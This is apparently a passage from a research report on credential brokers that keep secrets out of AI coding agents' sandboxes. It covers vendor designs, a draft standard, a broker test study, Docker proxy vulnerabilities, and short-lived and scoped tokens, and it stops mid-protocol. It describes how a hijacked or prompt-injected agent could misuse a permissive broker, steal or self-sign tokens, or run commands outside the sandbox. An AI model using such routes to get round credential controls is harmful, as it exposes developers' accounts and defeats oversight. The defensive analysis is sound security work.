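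For git, Anthropic uses the repository's token to clone the repository and then to "wire it into the local git remote". That phrase could mean that the token is stored in the sandbox's git settings, but *Managed Agents*, a republished copy of Anthropic's instructions for developers, states that the token never enters the container and that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after requests leave. Opening the pull request takes a separate connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. A proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool, so even the program that runs the model never has the credential.

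These arrangements didn't cover ordinary command-line tools that expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (June 2026) announced a feature that gives these tools a placeholder, which the service replaces with the real key on requests to approved domains. If the developer changes the key, running sessions use the new one on their next call. OpenAI's similar feature requires a new session to use a changed key.

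Docker's broker runs on the developer's computer and normally takes credentials from the operating system's password store. It can also fetch one by running a command, and for GitHub, Docker suggests a command that returns the token from the developer's own GitHub program. This is convenient, but the token carries all the access the developer has given that program, which leaves a lot of room for misuse through the broker. Docker also tells users to keep the programs that fetch credentials outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, a script in the sandbox could alter such a program, and the developer's computer would run the altered version without a sandbox.

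If the private package in the example is on GitHub's package registry, it needs extra setup because Docker's built-in GitHub rule doesn't cover that host. The developer registers a custom secret for the host, and npm's settings refer to a variable that holds the placeholder. When npm requests the package, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The installation scripts that npm then runs can read only the placeholder.

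### A draft standard for credential brokers

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a general architecture. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it as an individual in March 2026. No IETF working group has adopted it, and it was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

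CB4A splits the broker into a decision service and a delivery service. The agent identifies itself with a short-lived certificate and describes the action it is requesting. In Hartman's example, it asks for a 60-second credential to post a message in one Slack channel. The decision service checks the agent's identity, the action and the scope against its policy, and compares the request with the agent's past behaviour. It can approve the request, refuse it or ask a person to decide. If it approves, it sends a signed decision to the delivery service, which takes the stored credential from a vault and issues a temporary token.

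The agent also gives a reason for its request, but the decision service must ignore that reason because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman keeps the text only for investigating incidents.

The decision service never handles credentials, so an attacker who takes it over can't read them. They could still approve requests from an agent they also controlled, and the delivery service would issue the tokens. Taking over the delivery service would be worse because it has access to the vault. Hartman rates this threat as critical.

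Hartman then describes three ways to give an agent access:

- **Proxy gateway (Model A).** The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the credential and forwards it. The agent never holds a real credential.
- **Short-lived token minting (Model B).** The broker uses the stored credential to obtain a temporary token with a narrow scope and gives it to the agent, which then contacts the service directly.
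- **Credential wrapping (Model C).** The broker gives the agent the long-lived credential itself and arranges to revoke it afterwards. If the revocation fails, the credential stays valid indefinitely.

Hartman recommends minting as the main method and discourages credential wrapping except for old services that allow nothing else. A gateway adds a network hop to every request, can become a bottleneck, and has to understand the format of each service it handles. If it fails, the agent loses access to all those services. With minting, the broker handles only the request for a token, and the large cloud providers and GitHub already issue suitable tokens.

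But minting puts a real token in the sandbox, where the malicious package could steal it. The broker also can't check which branch a push goes to, because the push never passes through it.

Hartman addresses theft by tying each token to a cryptographic key through a standard called DPoP. The agent creates a pair of keys and signs every request with the private one, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. This would stop someone who found the token in a log from using it. It protects less against a build script, which may be able to copy the private key from the same sandbox. Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who has both the token and the private key can use the token.

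Posta argues that most companies today should reverse Hartman's preference and make the gateway the main method. DPoP works only if the service checks the signature, and services don't do this for GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most OAuth tokens for business software. Posta's company sells this kind of gateway, but the point about missing support doesn't depend on that. For a coding agent that runs strangers' build scripts, the gateway seems the better choice wherever it is practical.

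CB4A also requires operators to keep agents away from the vault, and recommends blocking direct connections to the services that the broker covers. Hartman warns that a hijacked agent won't use the broker voluntarily. But blocking direct connections is hard to reconcile with minting, in which the agent contacts the service directly. One of Hartman's suggestions is to have a proxy on the route check each token before letting the request through. This would resolve the conflict, but it would bring back part of the gateway that minting was meant to avoid.

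### What header replacement does not fit

Replacing a header works only when the client sends the secret itself. Amazon's cloud services instead expect the client to sign the request with a secret key. If a tool signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and swapping text afterwards can't fix it.

Claude Code's local proxy handles this by re-signing the request with the real key. It recognises these requests by the placeholder for the access key's public identifier, so the user has to mask both the identifier and the secret. The proxy can't recompute some signatures, including those on streaming uploads and on links that carry their own signature, so those requests fail. OpenAI recommends keeping a signing key in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool for the operation that needs the key. The agent can then ask the application to upload a file, for example, without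 being able to sign anything else.

SSH, which many developers use for git, poses a similar problem because the client proves its identity by signing with a private key, so there is no header to replace. Docker forwards signature requests to an SSH agent, a program on the developer's computer that holds private keys and signs on request. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but any script there can ask for a signature. The signature authenticates the connection rather than a particular push, so this setup can't restrict which branches the code pushes to. Docker also suggests using HTTPS addresses for git instead, which lets a broker add a token.

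Database connections use their own protocols. Vercel's firewall can let a sandbox connect to a Postgres database, but it ignores any rule for adding a credential to that connection. In Claude Code's local sandbox, most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy settings. The usual solution is again a tool outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes tools that take the agent's request and make the authenticated connection themselves. In the running example, such a tool could hold the database password and return only the test data. This also avoids decrypting the agent's traffic, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

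Some services expect the key in the web address. Docker substitutes the key in headers, so it doesn't handle these services, while Infisical's broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, including the address. This can expose the key if the broker also replaces the placeholder in text that the service publishes, as with the GitHub comment described earlier.

Other programs reject the broker's certificate. sandbox0's *Network Policy*, from a small sandbox provider, lists programs that accept only one particular certificate and runtimes that ignore the sandbox's list of trusted authorities. It also lists older programs that must read a real key from a file or variable. If nobody can change such a program or move it outside the sandbox, the remaining option is to give it a real credential with a narrow scope and short lifetime.

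### Hiding files and variables instead

A developer who runs an agent on a laptop may prefer something simpler than a broker. In Claude Code, the user can list credential files and environment variables to hide. Commands in the sandbox can't read the listed files, and Claude Code removes the listed variables before each command starts.

Like the variable filter in Codex, this suits credentials the task doesn't need. If the agent only has to fix a test, that includes the cloud credential but not the registry token.

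The user may also forget to list a file. It is safer to block reads of the whole home directory except the project, which hides any forgotten files elsewhere in that directory. But this protection covers only shell commands run in the sandbox. Claude's own file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Depending on the user's settings, Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

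Claude Code can also mask a credential by using a local proxy as a small broker. Commands get a placeholder that changes each session, and the proxy replaces it with the real value. The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to do this, and the user must turn decryption on. If the user forgets, the service receives the placeholder and rejects it, so the request fails but the credential isn't exposed.

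Masking part of a file can fail more dangerously, because it relies on a pattern the user supplies to pick out the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic chose this default for files that may contain no secret, and recommends blocking the file when the pattern might miss a secret. On a Mac, Claude Code normally blocks the whole file anyway, so a tool that needs the file won't work in the sandbox.

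## Does brokering hold up in tests, and how has it failed?

A credential broker has to keep the credential out of the sandbox and send it only where it belongs. Few tests of this have been published. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report one of the more detailed ones in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault.

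### Sixteen probes of one broker

The vault keeps a record, which Corvic calls a connector, for each outside service. The record holds the service's address, the credential and the header that carries it. Code in the sandbox receives only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the credential to requests sent to the service's address.

On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, one with a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub. Across the two experiments, they ran 16 probes in seven areas of security and fixed each probe's expected outcome in advance. Several probes used echo services, public websites that return a copy of each request, to show what the vault had added.

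| Where the researchers looked | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Names or values that resemble credentials | 20 variables, none suspicious |
| Files | Credentials in 12 common locations, or in folders where platforms place secrets | Nothing |
| A GitHub request before it left the program | A credential that the program could read | No credential |
| Internal addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds | Temporary credentials for the machine itself | No answer within six seconds |
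| Three echo services | The connector's credential in the returned copy | No credential |
| OpenAI's service, which had no connector | Signs that the vault had sent a credential there | OpenAI rejected the request because it carried none |
| GitHub's service | A successful request under the account's identity | Success, although the program supplied no credential |

All 16 probes had the expected outcome. The successful GitHub request is the positive control. Without it, the other results could have come from a vault that never added a credential. The requests to the echo services and OpenAI are the negative controls, which check that the vault doesn't add the credential to every request.

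The FRED connector did not work because its record configured the vault to put the key in the Authorization header. FRED requires the key in the web address, one of the cases where header replacement doesn't work, so it responded that the request had no key. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it leaked, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. They conclude that keeping credentials in one place doesn't guarantee correct settings, and recommend testing each connector against its service's requirements.

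This mistake was harmless because the request still went to the right service, but a connector record with the wrong address could send a working key to a stranger. The failure also weakens the first experiment, which had no positive control. The FRED key never appeared at the echo services, but there is no evidence that the vault was adding it to any request. Only the GitHub experiment shows a credential reaching its own service and no other.

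The researchers call their study purposive and small. They chose the probes deliberately and did not repeat them to measure variation, so the results can't show how often the vault would fail. They searched for credentials by their typical patterns, which can miss an unfamiliar format. They also left several likely weak points untested:

- **Redirects.** A service can answer a request by sending the client to another address, and a careless broker might send the credential there too.
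- **DNS rebinding.** An attacker who controls a domain name can change the network address behind it after the broker has checked it.
- **Token refresh.** The broker has to keep renewed tokens out of the sandbox too.

No probe tested whether the vault would refuse a harmful request to GitHub. The one successful request only read the account's identity. The experiments therefore give some evidence that brokering protects against credential theft, but almost none about misuse through the broker.

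*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy looks up each domain name once and connects to the address it has checked, which is meant to prevent DNS rebinding. The sandbox passed all 13 of Ghosh's own end-to-end checks, including one in which the proxy inserted a secret for the approved host but blocked it in the wrong header. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, on parts of the system that include the proxy's address handling and the code that removes secrets from responses. Ghosh fixed all nine findings from the fuzzing, which ordinary checks alone would probably have missed in some cases. Like the Corvic study, these tests don't address misuse, since the system does not judge what the agent sends to an approved host. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype broker and a plan for testing it against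 prompt injection and the misuse of tools and SSH.

### Which threats remain

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 25. The scores are the judgments of the vault's makers, who intend them only for setting priorities.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
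|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Connector with wrong settings | 9 | 6 |

The connector with too many privileges keeps the highest score because the vault doesn't change what the service allows the token to do, and the vault will authenticate a harmful request if its own rules allow it.

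Prompt injection has the next highest remaining score, because the attacker is trying to change what the agent does and may not need the credential. The drop from 25 to 12 may overstate the improvement, because a hijacked agent behind a permissive broker can still make the same requests as an agent that holds the token while the session lasts. The vault's rules would have to block the harmful requests, and the experiments didn't test whether they do.

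The score for sending a credential to the wrong service falls from 20 to 4. The lower score depends on the broker's own code being correct, but none of the eight threats is a flaw in the broker, such as the one Docker's broker had that autumn.

### An approval that Docker recorded but did not enforce

On November 30, 2026, the security researcher Peyton Kennedy disclosed the flaw described in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, and Docker released a fix the same day. The flaw affected third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations. The developer has to approve the credentials and domains that a kit requests.

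Docker saved the approved domains but never checked them again, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026). When the agent sent a request, the proxy checked only whether the developer had ever approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. It then sent the real key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed. Anyone who controlled an approved kit could publish an update that sent the key to their own server, and the developer would see no new prompt.

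Kennedy confirmed this for Anthropic's service with a dummy key and a private test server. Twelve other built-in integrations, including those for OpenAI and GitHub, use the same code. By December 1, no one had reported a real attack. The flaw first appeared on September 15 in version 0.43.0, which introduced the approval system. It remained until version 0.55.0, released eleven weeks later.

Other protections gave little help. A malicious update could also add the attacker's server to the sandbox's list of permitted destinations, so the egress policy would not have stopped the theft. Docker's log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval. And because Docker makes stored service keys available to every sandbox by default, the stolen key would often be the one the developer used everywhere. In Kennedy's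 tests, however, a kit could not impersonate one of Docker's built-in agents, and the approval prompt still defaulted to refusal.

In its entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker adds that an attack works only if the developer has already approved the service and then launches the altered kit. Docker rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10, while Kennedy rated it 6.9 on the same scale. They disagree about whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Kennedy's score seems more useful because preventing that harm is the main purpose of a credential broker.

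SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review earlier approvals and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. Such activity is hard to notice when the log omits the use of the key. A developer who launched an updated third-party kit during those eleven weeks would do better to replace the keys the kit could use, even without signs of theft.

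The flaw suggests that any broker should check each request's actual destination against its own record of what the developer approved, not against the kit's current settings. A new destination would then need a new approval, as Docker's instructions now describe. The instructions also describe separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, so approving a domain for one doesn't approve it for the other. A stricter broker could tie each approval to one exact action.

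Docker's proxy checked every request, as complete mediation requires, but it checked only that an approval existed, not what the approval covered. An automated test could catch this by approving a kit, changing its destination and confirming that no key is sent. Corvic's probes would have missed a similar fault because the connectors' settings stayed the same throughout.

### Other flaws in Docker's broker

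stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws in the product, includes two more in the credential proxy, both from October 8, 2026. One concerned logins. The code that hid new tokens and the code that routed requests used different rules to compare hostnames, so a script in the sandbox could get a login response past the masking. If the user completed the login, the real access and refresh tokens could enter the sandbox. Corvic's experiments left this part of a broker untested.

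The other flaw was that the proxy could forward a credential supplied by code in the sandbox along with the one it had added. This didn't expose the developer's credential, but some services might use the attacker's credential instead, and the data in the request would end up in the attacker's account. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork guards against this.

Docker also tightened a risky setting in version 0.51.0, released on November 3. The proxy stopped inserting custom secrets that had no destination host listed, according to Docker's release notes. Users had to add a host before those secrets would work again.

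A local broker also depends on the sandbox being isolated from the developer's computer. In September, Docker disclosed a critical flaw that let a malicious sandbox on a Mac read or change files on the host, and possibly run code there. An attacker with that access is on the same machine as the broker and may not need to trick it to get the secrets. The danger is greatest where the secrets are easy to read, such as on Linux computers without a password store, where Docker keeps them in a file that any process with read permission can copy.

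stack.watch counts twelve flaws in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, not including the kit flaw. That number doesn't show that Docker's broker is worse than others, because it depends on how hard people looked and how openly the company published what they found.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker that serves many agents holds many credentials, which makes it an attractive target. Infisical, which sells a broker, says brokering reduces the blast radius, or the reach of a compromise, from every agent to the broker. Critics can describe the same change as putting all the credentials in one place.

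Attackers have reached such collections of secrets before. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorized access to secrets stored for applications on its platform and advised affected users to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

Hartman opens the CB4A proposal with a larger case from March 2026. Attackers planted credential-stealing code in packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to reach many AI providers. The code collected provider keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from machines that ran the packages, and Hartman gives an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. Hartman presents the attack as a reason to adopt a broker, but it is also a warning about brokers, because LiteLLM, much like a broker, holds keys for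 many services and sits between them and their clients.

One safeguard is to split the broker into separate decision and delivery services, as CB4A does. An attacker who took over the decision service would still need a person's approval for some requests. The delivery service remains the weak point, so Hartman protects the vault behind it with a hardware security module, which guards keys and enforces its own access rules. The stricter those rules are, the less an attacker in the delivery service can take.

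Brokers can also give each sandbox its own identity. An attacker who hijacks one CB4A agent can act only as that agent, and only until its certificate expires. This protects other agents' credentials unless the attacker controls the broker. In Docker's simpler version, a user can restrict a stored key to one sandbox.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places a small, separate broker beside each agent. This could limit a break-in to one agent's credentials. The benefit shrinks if every broker holds the same keys, because an attacker then needs to break into only one.

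Short-lived credentials for the outside services make whatever a thief copies from the broker less useful, but Hartman's minting model still needs a long-lived credential in the vault. Docker can instead store only a reference to a secret in 1Password or Amazon's secrets service and fetch the secret when needed, keeping it for 55 minutes by default. A thief who copies Docker's store then finds no key, although an attacker who controls the running broker could still request one.

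The strength of the objection depends on where the credentials would otherwise be. The healthcare project's audit found them scattered across shell settings, project files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. Moving them to a broker that runs no untrusted code is a clear improvement, even though the broker becomes a better target. On a developer's laptop, most of the credentials were already in one home directory, so a local broker concentrates them only a little more. The objection is much stronger for a company that puts thousands of agents from different teams behind one broker, and giving each team its own broker would be worth the extra work.

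## How much do narrow scope and short expiry help?

Some programs work only with a real token in the sandbox, and under Hartman's minting model the credential broker deliberately puts one there. Even when the token stays outside, its scope limits what a hijacked agent can do if the broker's rules are too loose. In both cases, an operator can reduce the damage by creating a new token for each task, with only the permissions the task needs and an expiry soon after the task should finish.

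### How just-in-time issue works

In just-in-time issuance, a program proves its identity when it needs access. The issuer checks that identity against a policy and then makes a token for that occasion. The proof usually comes from the platform that started the program. An identity that belongs to a running program instead of a person is called a workload identity.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes how a GitHub Actions workflow can use one to get temporary credentials from a cloud provider. Suppose the agent in the running example works inside such a workflow, and its tests need data stored with Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

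1. In advance, the company creates a role in AWS, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. It also sets conditions on which workflows may use the role.
2. During the job, a step requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a signed statement of the repository, branch, workflow and run. The one in GitHub's example expires five minutes after issue.
3. The job sends the identity token to AWS, which verifies it and compares it with the role's conditions.
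4. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials, and the job uses them to read the test data.

The job needs no stored AWS credential. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the temporary credentials last an hour unless the caller requests a different period. The caller can also attach a session policy, a further list of permissions, and the credentials then allow only what both the role and the policy allow. Because the session policy is optional, if the request comes from inside the sandbox, a malicious script can make its own request without the policy and get all of the role's permissions. The role itself therefore has to be narrow, or a broker outside the sandbox has to make the request.

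GitHub describes the cloud token as valid only for a single job, but AWS credentials expire after a set time, even if the job ends sooner. If a ten-minute job requests credentials at the start and accepts the one-hour default, a thief who copied them can use them for 50 minutes after the job ends.

The protection in this arrangement comes mostly from the role's conditions. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* tells operators to set at least one, because otherwise untrusted repositories could request tokens for the company's cloud resources. A condition can require a particular repository and branch, but one that names only the owner accepts all of the owner's repositories. If a company gave up its GitHub name, someone else could register it, recreate the repository and match the old conditions. GitHub now adds permanent ID numbers to the identity of repositories created after July 15, 2026,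 but most older ones keep the previous format unless their owners opt in.

These conditions identify the workflow, but not all the code that runs in it. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attackers got their code into the release process by tampering with a cache of build files. According to the security company Rapid7, they took the publishing workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory without modifying the workflow. npm accepted the token because it came from the right workflow.

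### Tokens for one repository

For access to the code host, an operator can create a GitHub App, an integration that an organization installs on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. To get a token, a broker signs a short statement with the app's private key and sends it to GitHub with a list of repositories and permissions. This installation token expires after one hour, according to GitHub, and can't carry more access than the organization granted the app. In the running example, the broker would list one repository and the permissions to change its contents and open pull requests.

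Both lists are optional. If the broker omits the repositories, the token covers every repository in the installation, and if it omits the permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, and a programmer who forgets a field may not notice, because everything still works. The private key has to stay out of the sandbox, since anyone who has it can keep making new tokens.

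GitHub also limits how long the token for each GitHub Actions job can last. The table compares its lifetime with those of the other credentials.

| Credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| GitHub identity token | 5 minutes in GitHub's example |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour |
| AWS temporary credentials | 1 hour by default, or from 15 minutes to 12 hours on request |
| GitHub Actions job token | Until the job ends, up to 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on the project's own |
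| Fine-grained personal token | Up to 366 days under the default policy for organizations |
| Classic personal token | No expiry required |

Developers often keep personal tokens on their laptops, and these last much longer than the other credentials discussed here. GitHub (2024) announced that administrators could cap their lifetime at anything from 1 to 366 days. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Automated PAT Expiration* describes a cap of 90 days. GitHub doesn't revoke older tokens that exceed a new cap. It only blocks them from the organization's resources, so a thief could still use one on the developer's own repositories.

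### Standards that narrow a token or tie it to its holder

OAuth, the framework behind many of these tokens, has extensions that make them more specific. One extension, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues give the example of a service that has received a user's token and needs to call a second service. The first service sends the token and the address it wants to reach to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The authorization server returns a new token for that address, valid for one minute. If the registry supported token exchange, a broker could trade a developer's broad token for one that can only download packages.

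The program can also specify a scope, but if it requests several scopes at several services, the request covers every scope at every service. A broker that needs to read from one service and write to another should therefore request two tokens. The new token can name both the developer and the agent, so that a log shows who acted for whom. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) recommends this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Each tool would then allow only actions that the user and the agent are each permitted to take.

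The exchange doesn't cancel the original token, so it helps only if the original stays outside the sandbox. A script that finds only the narrow token can do what that token permits until it expires, but one that finds the original has all of the developer's access. It may also be able to trade the original for more tokens if the authorization server doesn't check who is making the request.

Rich authorization requests, which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9396, can describe access more precisely than ordinary OAuth scopes. A scope is a short label, such as "repo", and the service decides what it covers. A rich request specifies the type of access and details such as the permitted actions and the resource. A code host could define a push permission that names a repository and a branch, which would prevent an agent's token from being used to push to the main branch, with no need for a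 special git proxy. The standard supplies only the format, so each service has to define and enforce the details. A hijacked agent could still push malicious code to the permitted branch.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a text. Without the key, nobody can compute the code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The issuer computes the first code from its secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, or caveat, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

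```
code 0 = HMAC(secret key, identifier)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "downloads only")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "expires at 15:00")
```

The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and the last code. The issuer has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that the caveats are genuine. Someone who receives code 2 can add more caveats but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier code. The agent's program could therefore give the package manager a download-only version of its own token. This protects the original token only if the installation script can't read it.

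Token exchange, rich requests and macaroons limit what a token permits, whereas DPoP (RFC 9449), the standard Hartman proposes for minted tokens, limits who can use it. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) specify that the signature on each request covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The signature doesn't cover the request body, where git puts the branch name.

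Malicious code in the sandbox may not need to copy the private key. Fett and colleagues explain that in a web browser, the key can be impossible to copy, but malicious code in the application can still use it to sign its own requests. They conclude that there is most likely no feasible defence at this level. The code can also sign proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker along with the token. A server can prevent that by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied. A build script could carry out the same attacks if it can use the agent's signing key from the sandbox.

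### What a thief gets from a 90-day token and a one-hour token

Suppose the developer in the running example has a personal token that lasts 90 days and covers 40 repositories, and could instead use an installation token that lasts one hour and covers only the repository with the failing test. If a token is equally likely to be stolen at any moment of its life, it will have half its life left on average, which is 45 days for the personal token and 30 minutes for the installation token.

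The thief may not use the token immediately. Let *L* be the token's lifetime and *d* the delay between theft and first use. The share of stolen tokens that still work after the delay is (*L* − *d*)/*L*, and those tokens have (*L* − *d*)/2 left on average. Multiplying the two gives an average usable time of (*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*), or zero if the delay is longer than the lifetime. For short delays, this is close to *L*/2 − *d*.

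| Delay before first use | Average usable time, 90-day token | Average usable time, one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 45 days | 29 minutes 50 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 45 days | 7 minutes 30 seconds |
| 60 hours | 42.5 days | None |
| 30 days | 20 days | None |

Short expiry works best when a credential sits unnoticed in a log or an old file, or when thieves collect credentials and use them later. The 60-hour delay in the table comes from an attack on Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its build machines ran malicious TanStack code at 19:21 UTC on May 11, within about a minute of the first malicious release. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the attackers' first malicious commit to 07:21 on May 14.

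The company had noticed the attack on the first day and replaced many tokens, but it missed one because staff had wrongly judged a workflow to be unaffected, Grafana Labs (2026) explained in an earlier update. The attackers used the missed credential to copy all of the company's repositories and then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. A one-hour token stolen that evening would have expired at least 59 hours before the first malicious commit, even if nobody knew about the theft. This would not be true of an app's private key, which thieves could use to make new tokens. Narrower scope would have helped too, because the missed credential gave access to every repository.

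Expiry offers far less protection against an automated attack. The attackers published all 84 malicious TanStack versions within six minutes, and a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has at least that long left nine times out of ten. The attacker's odds are even better in the running example, because the agent installs dependencies near the start of the task, when the token is almost new.

Multiplying the number of repositories by the usable time gives one measure of exposure, though harm doesn't grow steadily with time. For an immediate theft, the personal token exposes 1,800 repository-days and the installation token about 0.02, a difference of 86,400 times. The shorter life accounts for a factor of 2,160 and the narrower scope for a factor of 40. A script that can do all its damage in a minute gains nothing from a longer-lived token, so only the narrower scope limits it. Neither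 limit protects the task's own repository, since the script can copy its code or push to it within seconds.

The operator can also delay issuing the write token. The agent in the example doesn't need to push until the tests pass, so the broker can issue a read-only token first and create the write token after they pass. The installation script will have finished by then, with no write token to steal. It could still get one by leaving a process running in the sandbox or by altering files that the agent runs later.

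### What limits these measures in practice

Many services offer permissions that are broader than the task requires. GitHub's permission to change a repository's contents applies to every branch, so preventing the agent from changing the main branch requires a rule in the repository or a proxy that can interpret git requests. AWS permissions can be more exact, but AWS limits session policies to 2,048 characters, which leaves little room for a long list of individual files.

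Narasimha gives another example from Kubernetes, where role permissions can allow an agent to change how many copies of a service are running but can't stop it from setting that number to zero. Narasimha adds a second check, on the Kubernetes server, that inspects the content of each change. This check applies even if an attacker steals the agent's token and contacts the server directly. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

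Sometimes a legitimate job needs broad access. The workflow identity that the TanStack attackers used could publish all 42 packages. If the project normally releases those packages together, a token limited to one of them would have broken its release process.

Some tasks last longer than their tokens. A GitHub Actions job can run for five days on a project's own machines, but GitHub can refresh the job's token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub recommends a personal token or another form of authentication. The longest jobs can therefore end up with the longest-lived credentials, even though people are probably least likely to watch those jobs closely.

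Automatic renewal avoids this but can recreate standing access. GitHub's programming library makes a new installation token whenever the old one expires. If the library runs in the sandbox, the app's private key has to be there too, where a script could copy it. If a broker outside the sandbox handles renewal, a stolen copy of a token still stops working within the hour. But a script that remains in the sandbox can use each new token as it arrives, so over an eight-hour task it gets as many hours of access as it would with a single eight-hour token. The broker should set a final deadline for the task and stop renewing when the agent finishes.

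It can also revoke the last token at that point. GitHub (2020) introduced a way to do this for installation tokens. If the task takes ten minutes and the theft happens at a random moment during it, revocation cuts the thief's average remaining time from 55 minutes to five.

Revoking credentials after an attack is slower, because someone first has to work out which ones the attackers could have reached. Grafana Labs confirmed the compromise at 17:39 on May 16 and finished replacing or suspending the last potentially accessible credential almost 30 hours later, more than six days after the original theft. Token exchange adds to this work because, as Jones and colleagues explain, revoking the original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that a program obtained with it.

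Changes in token format may also affect revocation. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began moving installation tokens to a "stateless" format, which puts signed details such as the app and the installation in the token itself. A service can check the signature without looking the token up in a database, but it then needs another way to learn whether the token has been revoked. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention a change to revocation. An operator who relies on revocation should test that a revoked token stops working.

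Choosing the scope is often the hardest part, because a coding agent decides on its steps as it works. The failing test in the example might turn out to be caused by a bug in a shared library whose repository the token doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues observe that complicated access settings lead to mistakes and excessive privileges even among technical users. They describe short-lived identities for individual tasks as one way to support least privilege, but consider dividing an agent into parts that each have only the privileges they need to be an open problem.

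One reasonable approach is to start with a single repository and let the agent request more access during the task. A hijacked agent could make the same request, so the decision has to rest with a fixed policy or a person, as it does in Hartman's design. For the shared library, read access to the second repository would probably be enough to find the bug. The developer could then start a separate task to fix it, with a new token that covers only the library.

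## Can a credential be limited to one operation?

A token that covers one repository for one hour still lets a hijacked agent push any number of commits until the hour ends. The agent in the running example only needs permission to push one particular commit to one particular branch, once. A one-operation credential is meant to authorize one exact action, such as this push, and to become invalid once the action is carried out.

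Git makes a push easy to specify. It identifies each commit by a hash, a short string computed from the commit's contents and history, so any change to the files produces a different hash. If a permission names the repository, the branch and the hash, a malicious package can't add changes after the developer has approved the push. The package can still change the files before the agent creates the commit, in which case the hash covers those changes too and the developer has to notice them before approving the push.

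Even after a developer approves an exact push, a script might alter the request, the agent might repeat the push, or the developer might withdraw the approval just before the push happens. Three designs published in 2026 each focus on one of these problems.

### A signature for one push

SUDP, the protocol that Yu and colleagues propose, is mainly concerned with altered requests and stolen credentials. The agent proposes an operation, the user authorizes it, and a custodian carries it out. The custodian is a credential broker that can use a credential only with the user's signed permission, called a grant. A push would work like this:

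1. The agent runs an ordinary git push, with a reference in place of the credential.
2. The broker turns the request into a fixed description: the repository, branch and commit, the credential to use, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian sends this to the user's device with a fresh random value, which it will accept only once and only for a few minutes.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user approves, a passkey (a signing key that never leaves the device) signs a hash of the description and the random value.
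4. The custodian recomputes the hash from the description it received, checks the signature and crosses off the random value.
5. The custodian unlocks the credential, pushes the commit and returns only the result to the agent.

With H as the hash function, the passkey signs this value:

```
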